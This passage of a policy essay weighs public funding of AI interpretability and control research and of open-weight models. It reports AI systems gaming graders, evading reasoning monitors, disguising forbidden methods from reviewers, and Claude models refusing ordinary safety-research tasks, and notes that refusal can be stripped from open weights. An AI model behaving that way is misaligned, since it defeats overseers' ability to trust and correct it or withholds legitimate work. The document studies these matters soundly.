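The Pentagon also funds related research through a more traditional program, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that 20 teams will share $150 million in the 2026 round. Reviewers received 451 short proposals, asked for 74 full ones and funded about 4% of the initial pool. Awards average $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year. This is the same annual rate as AI Forge's cap, but MURI teams have longer to pursue an idea, provided they make progress and Congress supplies the money.

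One of the current MURI awards is for more transparent and reliable AI systems, though most MURI projects have nothing to do with AI. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a team of five universities, led by Rutgers, that will combine models that learn from data with systems that follow explicit logical rules. The team plans to release open-source software and test it on problems such as emergency response.

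DARPA is making a similar bet with CLARA, a programme it launched in February 2026. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), DARPA thinks companies add logical reasoning to language models as an afterthought and that the resulting systems offer only weak assurance. It wants researchers to build the two together so that a system can back its answers with a logical proof. If this works, researchers will have less need to decipher the system afterwards. But today's frontier models are not built this way, and companies won't replace them unless the alternative performs about as well.

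NSF's main contribution to interpretability is the $9 million it gave in 2024 to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing resource. The project is based at Northeastern University in Boston and uses a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It addresses the difficulty of running large models, which need more chips than most university groups can spare. The 405 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so just holding the model in memory requires 11 of the 80-gigabyte chips that were standard in data centres when the model was released.

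The Fabric keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share them. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of the model's internal signals to record or change and sends it to the Fabric over the internet. The Fabric runs the program on the model and returns the results. Bau's team has released the software, NNsight, for free and described the system in a peer-reviewed paper.

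The Fabric is a cheap way to support a whole field. A $1.5 million grant funds one team for a year, whereas $9 million for the Fabric lets any interested researcher run experiments inside a very large model. But the Fabric doesn't pay the researchers, and it can only host models whose weights it has. Research on it therefore depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of capable models, and the findings may not hold for the closed models that many people use.

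The American government has also combined public and charitable money. In 2023 NSF joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the related foundation Good Ventures in a $20 million programme for research on safe AI systems. Britain has since taken this approach much further.

### Britain's two programmes

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project covers control and alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The original partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud computing business, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon supplied computing credits worth up to £5 million.

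In February 2026 UK AISI announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the Alignment Project and that its total funding had risen to £27 million (about $36 million), close to AI Forge's $40 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. UK AISI also named the first 60 projects, in eight countries, and planned a second round for the summer. Even if those projects received the whole £27 million, they would get only £450,000 each on average, about two-fifths of AI Forge's cap. The Alignment Project is thus making many smaller grants. It has not yet had time to produce much research, but it selected the first projects only about seven months after applications opened.

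Pooling has allowed UK AISI to nearly double its fund in less than a year without British taxpayers paying for the whole increase. One worry is that AI companies are funding research that might show their products to be unsafe. OpenAI said its money would not affect how UK AISI chose projects, and it contributed only about a fifth of the total, so its withdrawal would not end the project. Companies may still influence the research indirectly, because a professor who hopes for another grant, or for access to a company's models, has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. This problem is less serious with several companies, charities and governments in the pool than with a single sponsor.

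The UK's other programme, Safeguarded AI, is much more narrowly focused. It aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, similar to those engineers give for a bridge. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modelled partly on DARPA, set aside £59 million for it in 2024.

Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise safety requirement, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below one in a million per day. The AI then proposes a plan, along with a proof that the plan meets the requirement. A much simpler program checks the proof and rejects the plan if the proof fails, so nobody has to understand how the AI came up with the plan.

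The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If the engineers forget that cold weather can freeze a gas pipeline, a plan with a flawless safety proof may still lead to a blackout. For a chatbot, it is hard even to say what the equivalent model would be. The method therefore suits power networks and factories better than general-purpose assistants.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a new organization that would develop the machine-learning part of the system. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and concentrated on the mathematical tools, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly at mathematics and programming that a specialized effort looked less necessary. Researchers at universities and small companies have used the programme's money to publish mathematics and early software, but they have not yet shown that the whole system works on something as complicated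 as a national grid.

### Canada and the European Union

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has given 27 million Canadian dollars of its budget to CIFAR, a research organization in Toronto, to run a research programme. CIFAR's first grants in 2025 were for 100,000 Canadian dollars each over one year. It later gave two larger teams 700,000 dollars each over two years, one to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence and the other to reduce models' bias against dialects. Both subjects are useful but only distantly related to the inner workings of frontier models. Canada's share in the Alignment Project supports research closer to that subject for relatively little money.

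The European Union tends to fund this research through large networks. TAILOR, which ran from 2020 to 2024, spent €12 million on trustworthy AI across more than 50 universities, institutes and companies. ELSA, a network for secure and safe AI, started in 2022 with 26 founding members and about €10 million for three years. Divided evenly, TAILOR's funding would have given each member less than €60,000 a year, enough to pay for one junior researcher in some countries.

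These networks have published research agendas, papers and benchmarks, and they help European researchers find each other. They are less suited to difficult experiments on very large models, because such experiments need a lot of money in one place. The European Commission also writes the topics for most such grants into work programmes well before the research begins, so it can't easily redirect the money when the technology changes.

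### Comparing the designs

| Programme | Typical award | Access to models | Sharing of results | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million for one year, plus computing | Frontier models promised | Permissive licence expected | Defence officials and AI companies |
| MURI | About $7.5 million over five years | None specified | Depends on the team | Military research offices |
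| National Deep Inference Fabric | Shared equipment, $9 million in total | Inside open-weight models | Free software and a published paper | Each researcher |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing | Computing credits; advice from UK AISI | Depends on the project | UK AISI sets themes; researchers propose projects |
| Safeguarded AI | Varies, £59 million in total | Not central to the research | Papers and software | ARIA's programme director |
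| Canada's CIFAR grants | C$100,000 for one year | None specified | Depends on the project | CIFAR and its researchers |
| EU networks | About €10–12 million over three or four years | None specified | Papers and benchmarks | European Commission |

The Alignment Project has the best record on speed so far, since it has chosen its winners and they have had time to start work. AI Forge may prove faster once it is running, because its applications are short and universities have already told DARPA how quickly they can sign a contract. Long negotiations after the competition would cancel most of that advantage.

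Researchers studying how a frontier agent fails over hundreds of steps need the latest closed models and plenty of credits, which AI Forge is meant to provide. The National Deep Inference Fabric is better for tracing the internal cause of a single answer, although its models are less capable. No government programme has yet announced routine access to the internals of the best closed models. Such access would probably be the most valuable contribution AI companies could make to AI Forge, and the hardest to get from them, because the weights are their most valuable secret.

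Letting defence officials and companies choose the research questions makes it more likely that somebody will use the answers, but it tends to leave out civilian problems, such as explaining medical decisions to patients. The Alignment Project gives researchers more freedom, and the Fabric gives them almost complete freedom. Interpretability is a young field, and officials should not be too sure they know the right questions, so there is a good case for funding both approaches.

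AI Forge's weakest feature is that its awards last only 12 months. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so a professor can't safely recruit a student on such a short grant. The money is more likely to go to postdoctoral researchers and projects already under way. The published award process ends with the demonstration and includes no renewal. If the council could extend the best projects for two or three more years, DARPA would keep its quick competition and could still drop the failures after 12 months.

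## Is interpretability and control research a good use of public money?

Some interpretability and control research is a good use of public money. Governments have a good case for funding work that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as independent checks on interpretability methods and research on problems that only armies and spy agencies face. The case is weaker for inventing techniques that frontier companies already want and can afford to develop. AI agents can also now invent some of these techniques for a few dollars an hour.

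### The argument for funding

People who use AI where mistakes cost lives need to predict when it will fail, and they can't do that with current methods. Companies spend mostly on research that pays off soon, so some of the necessary work won't happen unless the government funds it. The Federation of American Scientists and DARPA both make roughly this argument, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

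Operators don't always need to understand a machine to predict its failures. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, recalls in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that engineers ran steam engines long before physicists could explain them. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown how often the drugs fail. Testing can also show how often an AI system fails, if the tests resemble real use. Tests won't resemble use in a war, because the enemy will look for inputs that nobody tried. Understanding also matters where the law requires reasons for a decision, as Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed in a 2025 essay.

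The Federation repeats a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. Adoption has gone ahead anyway, and DARPA describes AI as already entering "warfighting functions". This weakens the claim that opacity will hold back adoption, but it strengthens the safety argument because more people now depend on systems that nobody fully understands.

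The evidence that present methods fall short has grown in 2026. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. In some tests Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects such monitoring to have little value where it matters most. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, researchers may have to look at its internal activity to find this out.

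Interpretability may not be ready in time to help. The Federation cites a company estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, and a forecast of human-level AI as early as 2027. It concludes that the government should speed up interpretability research. It is equally reasonable to conclude that control research should come first, because a locked-down test machine is useful even if nobody understands the model running on it.

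The claim about companies is the weakest part of the argument. DARPA calls the military's problems "underfunded and under-explored" but doesn't estimate current spending or how much would be enough. Private money is evidently available for the field in general, since investors valued Goodfire, an interpretability startup, at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

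DARPA's claim is more plausible for some of the problems AI Forge covers than for others. Every company that sells agents wants to know why they fail on long tasks, but few commercial customers need an agent that can work with secret and unclassified files without leaking secret material into the unclassified ones. Public money is much more likely to add something on the second problem.

The Federation's best proposal, which takes account of this, is for agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. The agencies would use their knowledge of national security threats to help attack models meant for high-stakes use, and the researchers would look for the internal causes of any weaknesses and repair them. The Federation also hopes that interpretability will help developers correct outdated facts in a model or make it forget memorized secrets without damaging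 its other abilities. Those tools would be valuable, but companies could sell them, so it is less obvious why taxpayers should pay for them.

### Can anyone understand a large model from the inside?

The case for funding also depends on whether the research can succeed, which interpretability researchers dispute. They first looked for single artificial neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, but mostly found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that in 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

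The leading technique was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognize. In one well-known demonstration, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, and its model Claude started mentioning the bridge in unrelated answers.

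Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

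The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritizing fundamental work on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

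Other researchers have reached similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at tasks that had seemed to suit them, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the autoencoders recovered 9% of the true features in an artificial test where the researchers knew those features in advance.

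In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that a model whose weights fill terabytes can't have an accurate explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If it did, engineers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. Any short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also review a decade of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

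This is a good argument against expecting a complete account of a frontier model, but people often need much less. A mechanic can explain why one engine stalled without describing every part of it. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that an imperfect method is worthwhile if it helps someone find out whether a model is pretending to be well behaved.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to keep looking inside models. They favour studying patterns across many neurons, an approach that Hendrycks helped develop, and they say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. DARPA's definition of interpretability covers that work too. Their essay is therefore more useful for deciding which interpretability research to fund than for deciding whether to fund any.

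The practical successes of 2025 and 2026 have mostly come from a partial understanding of how models work. In January 2026 Anthropic described a defence against jailbreaks that combines linear probes with other classifiers and runs its most compute-intensive checks only on suspicious conversations. The system needed about a fortieth as much computing power as the version Anthropic compared it with, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. These results came partly from the probes and partly from the two-stage design.

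An Anthropic experiment from March 2025 suggests that a university or government is at a serious disadvantage in finding a model's flaws if it can see only the model's answers. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores by exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Interpretability tools called sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of interpretability.

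That same month, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude wrote a rhyming couplet and found that it had picked "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the second line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. This was a discovery about how language models work, but it isn't needed to make a model safer.

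The mood changed again on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. His main example was an image-recognition neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers had cited it as proof that models use a single neuron to represent unrelated ideas. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects V shapes.

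In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. For the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles", the two opposite directions in which a neuron can respond, have one main function.

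With a sample of 500, chance could move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points. The definition of a single meaning matters far more, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and helped run the 2025 tests there, thinks Cammarata's is too generous. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, considers the work important but warns that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning might combine with others to contribute to a harmful plan.

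An outside team could test Cammarata's labels by using them to predict how Qwen3-32B will behave on new inputs, and comparing the predictions with those of a linear probe. The weights are public, so the team wouldn't need Goodfire's permission. A government grant would suit this test because Goodfire benefits if people believe the labels, its competitors may prefer to work on their own methods, and every agency thinking of relying on interpretability needs to know the result.

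### Objections to the public programmes

Leading companies already do much of this research and publish some of it, so public grants may just pay for more of the same. Company researchers also work closely with those at universities and non-profits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and several non-profits. This collaboration spreads knowledge quickly, but it may also spread fashions, which would help explain why so many researchers took up sparse autoencoders at once. Public funders can reduce that risk by supporting unfashionable methods and researchers who try to show that popular ones don't work.

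Universities also lack frontier models and the computing power to run them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released a free set of sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models, explaining that the cost of training a full set limited research outside industry. Such releases are valuable, but the company chooses which models they cover. Shared public equipment, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, gives researchers more choice.

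Academic researchers can still do useful work with small models, because checking a technique usually costs much less than inventing one and applying it to a frontier model. But it is hard to know whether the results also hold for frontier models. A public programme could ask companies to repeat the most important experiments on their closed models and report the outcome, which would be easier for them to agree to than handing over the weights.

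Grants may also be too slow to keep up with the field. Researchers were excited about sparse autoencoders in 2023, but by early 2025 disappointment was widespread. A three-year project to improve them, approved in 2023, might have spent its last year on a method that a leading laboratory was moving away from. Funding a good group for several years and letting it change direction would avoid this without making every grant as short as AI Forge's, provided officials can accept not knowing in advance what research they are funding.

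Better understanding of models may also speed up gains in their capabilities. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists capability gains and dual use among the field's risks, and Ball expects a mature science of interpretability to make models perform better and more safely. Some findings can directly help attackers. In 2024 researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Developers can use this to strengthen refusals, but anyone with the weights can remove the direction to stop the model refusing.

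Companies already have strong reasons to improve capabilities, so a few million dollars in public grants probably makes little difference to the overall pace. The risk is higher for specific findings that make safeguards easy to remove. Funders can deal with those case by case, for example by giving developers time to respond before publication. Control research on containment and monitoring carries less of this risk, although making agents easier to control also helps companies sell them.

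The military's role creates a different problem, because DARPA sometimes takes a position on questions that a civilian researcher might want to investigate. One of AI Forge's original challenges concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA assumes that the military benefits outweigh the risks and asks only how to make such systems secure. The challenge therefore doesn't fund research into whether soldiers should use them at all.

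Most of the other challenges are less contentious, and some of the results would help hospitals as much as armies. But hospitals have no say in AI Forge's priorities, so the programme is a poor substitute for civilian funding, even if it is reasonable for the Pentagon to run.

### AI agents as researchers

In August 2026 there was strong evidence that AI can do some of this research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These behaviours included deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and agreeing with users who are wrong.

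Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any model whose general abilities had clearly declined. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

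For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average.

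Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, not counting the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea.

This comparison favors the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. In three of the seven cases, no human idea improved the model without damaging its general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. Even so, a public funder should hesitate before paying a professor for a year to look for better ways to reduce a failure that benchmarks already measure well.

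The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. A few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. The monitors caught these, but they could miss a more determined cheat. The authors also warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to score.

Much of the most important safety research is hard to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human expert would agree on an estimated 77%. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points, so even the best one may have done little better than chance.

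Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, getting 69% right. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how neatly a proposal answers its question. A grant applicant could exploit the same weakness in an automated reviewer.

The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after they talked in pairs, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. Some disagreements disappeared because one person had misread the proposal. A funding panel such as AI Forge's council could easily copy this method by having reviewers score alone, discuss their differences and then score again.

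*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion for research more generally. It gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The models often chose similar tasks and methods but seldom the same concrete plans. When experts rated both without knowing which were which, the AI proposals fell furthest below the human papers on expected success, partly because published papers usually describe something that worked. But the AI ideas with no human counterpart scored worst, so they were probably not good ideas that researchers had missed.

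These results support funding people who can choose problems and build good tests, and giving them plenty of computing time. Agents can try hundreds of fixes, but somebody must first make a benchmark to test them on. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize for one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Good benchmarks are therefore becoming more valuable, and they are a natural thing for governments to fund because every developer can use a public one.

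Published research may also become more valuable. In one trial, removing the agents' literature review reduced their improvement by almost nine percentage points. The figure is rough because it comes from a single run, but the agents clearly relied on existing ideas. For example, their jailbreak fixes used the 2024 finding about refusal. If companies publish less, agents elsewhere will have less to build on.

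Funders should also be careful about replacing junior researchers with AI agents to save money. People generally learn to judge experiments by running some, including bad ones. The lasting benefits of DARPA's Explainable AI programme came largely from the people it trained. A government that stops training junior researchers now will have fewer experts in ten years to check the agents' work.

### How to tell whether the money made a difference

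In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability but warned that the plan would remain aspirational without funding, staff and timelines. Funding, staff and timelines are necessary, but they only show that a programme exists.

DARPA plans to judge AI Forge partly by whether it creates a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and reliable benchmarks. Evidence that people use the tools would be better, because a partnership can last for years without anyone using them. For example, an AI company might use a publicly funded method to check a model before release, or an agency might delay a system because a tool predicted a failure that later tests confirmed.

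Adoption still doesn't prove the public money was necessary. DARPA could investigate this by following the teams that narrowly miss an award. If most of them find other funding and do the work anyway, AI Forge is probably adding little. There would be few such teams, but the individual cases would be informative.

Results that companies had little reason to seek would be more convincing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. A developer might run the same test but would have less reason to publish an embarrassing result. Such tests also matter more as companies hand safety research over to AI agents.

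Public money can also support theory with no obvious product. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, one of whom works at UK AISI, try to define what it means for an explanation to fit a model. If other researchers can turn the definition into a practical test, buyers will have a way to compare rival tools.

Negative results should count as successes. Companies sometimes report that a favourite technique has failed, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders, but they have much less reason to do so once they are selling it. If an AI Forge team showed that a popular interpretability product could not predict failures, the Pentagon could avoid relying on it. The company selling the product would probably never have paid for that experiment.

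## How do governments encourage open-weight releases?

Much university research on interpretability depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. Governments encourage this by funding open models, providing access to supercomputers, running competitions and setting lighter rules for developers who publish weights. Public funding has produced some unusually transparent models, but they are much less capable than the best open-weight models. The best ones come mostly from Chinese companies, which publish weights mainly for commercial reasons. In October 2026, China's government began supervising weight releases more closely.

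### Grants for fully open models

The main American grant is the $152 million that NSF and Nvidia awarded to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in August 2025. The project lasts five years, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*, so it has about $30 million a year. Not all of the $152 million is cash. Nvidia's $77 million consists of "technology, resources, and expertise", according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, and its value depends partly on what Nvidia charges for its own chips.

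Ai2 switched on the project's computing cluster in May 2026, nine months after the award. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) credits the project with several early results. One is Molmo 2, a model that understands video, whose 8-billion-weight version beat the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on important benchmarks. Another is Olmo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases matched earlier models with only about half as much training data. At least some of this work came out before the cluster was running, so it is too early to judge what the new chips have added.

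Ai2 publishes its models' training data, code and intermediate versions as well as their weights. It estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into experiments rather than the final model. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million on computing spends $8.2 million of it on experiments. If the company publishes only the weights, a competitor may have to spend much of that $8.2 million again to learn the same lessons. Publishing the training data also allows research that weights alone do not. Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used Ai2's Olmo to study how a model's grasp of a fact depends on how often the names in it appeared in the training data. This study would not have been possible with Kimi K3, because its developer has not released the data.

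The European Union's counterpart is OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, about €20 million of it from the EU. Some 20 universities, companies and computing centres are supposed to produce open models covering all the EU's official languages by early 2028. By late 2025 the project had helped to release 38 small models, each with about 2 billion weights and trained mainly on one language. They are useful for comparing training data in different languages but cannot compete with leading chatbots. The project's budget is a quarter of Ai2's and is divided among many more organizations.

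### What Switzerland got from Apertus

Apertus is a good case for judging what a government gains from a public model, because its developers have disclosed almost everything about it. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, released under a licence that permits commercial use, according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

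The larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training computing used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many.

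The Swiss team used Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, so it did not pay a market price. A chip like those in Alps can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the final training run would have taken about 4.4 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, renting the chips would have cost roughly $9 million to $13 million. This estimate excludes salaries, the smaller model and all earlier experiments. If experiments took 82% of the computing, as in some of Ai2's projects, the computing alone would have been worth $50 million or more.

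On the team's own tests of general knowledge and common sense, the larger model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released 14 months earlier. It was somewhat behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was almost a year old, and further behind in programming and mathematics. Some early users called Apertus "unusable". An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, estimates it was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

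In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can interpret images and reasons better than the previous version. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. The new version followed instructions better and more often indicated when it lacked information. But it still made claims unsupported by its sources more often than commercial models did, and Liip has not used it for a client.

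Apertus has passed four million downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one automated system can download a model thousands of times. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 organizations or projects running it and more than 100 modified versions. Qwen has about 151,000 modified versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

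People who use Apertus often want something the larger companies don't offer. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in many languages and can't send them to just any foreign company. About 40% of the model's training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. Singapore's national AI programme built a version for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it could check exactly what data the original was trained on.

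Apertus gave Switzerland a decent translation model, a valuable research object and a group of people who know how to train large models. It is not a substitute for ChatGPT, which Lavrovsky says was never the aim. The model will stay useful only if the spending continues. The team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027, and the project already takes a large enough share of Switzerland's public computing for other researchers to question the allocation.

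### Access to public computers

NAIRR, the American shared computing resource, supports AI research of every kind, so it helps open models only indirectly. Researchers can use it to run and adapt downloaded models that they could not otherwise afford to operate. The Wilson Center reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

The Wilson Center found that the government had not created the spot or forward markets for computing power that the AI Action Plan proposed. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced plans for private platforms to finance computing, but the plans still depended on final agreements and would mainly help companies that buy large amounts of computing power.

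The European Union has tied access to computing more directly to publication. It shares ownership of several supercomputers with its member countries through a body called EuroHPC. In 2024, four small companies won a competition for €1 million and 8 million chip-hours, to be divided between them. In return, they had to either release their models under a licence that allowed at least non-commercial use or publish their research findings. This condition was weak, since a company could meet it by publishing a paper without releasing its weights.

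One of the winners, the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, did publish its model. It used about 2 million chip-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, to train TildeOpen, which has 30 billion weights and covers 34 languages. Few large companies put much effort into small languages such as Latvian, so a modest public contribution to work on these languages is the most likely to produce a model that would not otherwise exist.

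### South Korea's competition

South Korea's government provides chips to the teams competing in its sovereign model project and expects them to publish their weights. The three remaining teams are getting 120 billion won (about $89 million) worth of chips for the second half of 2026, or about $30 million each. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, quotes an official who based these figures on the cost of renting the chips for six months.

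On 18 August the science ministry cut the field from four teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. It eliminated Motif Technologies, whose model scored highest of the four on the most widely watched measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several hard benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31.

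The scoring system explains much of this odd result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so if the ministry converted scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth 4 points, while the gap between the best and worst teams on user opinion was 5. The ministry said Motif's technology was world-class but its model was less usable. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores. The objection apparently failed, since the ministry still listed the same three teams in October.

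A government that wants its own companies to adopt a model has good reason to care about usability, but this scoring had no separate category for openness. The teams published the weights of their first models in early 2026, each under a licence it chose, so each company decides what rights the public gets.

The competition has helped Korean developers catch up. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다* reports that Motif's model ranked about sixth in the world among open-weight models, and that the gap between the best Korean model and the world leader on the index narrowed from 19 points to 16. This implies that the leader scored 63, so Motif reached about 75% of the top score, against an official target of 95%. The best remaining team reached 59%.

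In October the ministry said it would keep the competition, with two winners due in February 2027, and start a separate programme for frontier models. The new programme's proposed budget is 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), including 3.85 trillion for chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The National Assembly still has to approve the money. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said officials had to reconsider the original target because models had improved so quickly since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. It is unclear whether companies in the frontier programme would have to publish their weights. The government is spending this much to avoid depending on foreigners, so it may not want to share the resulting models with them.

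### Did China's government cause the Chinese releases?

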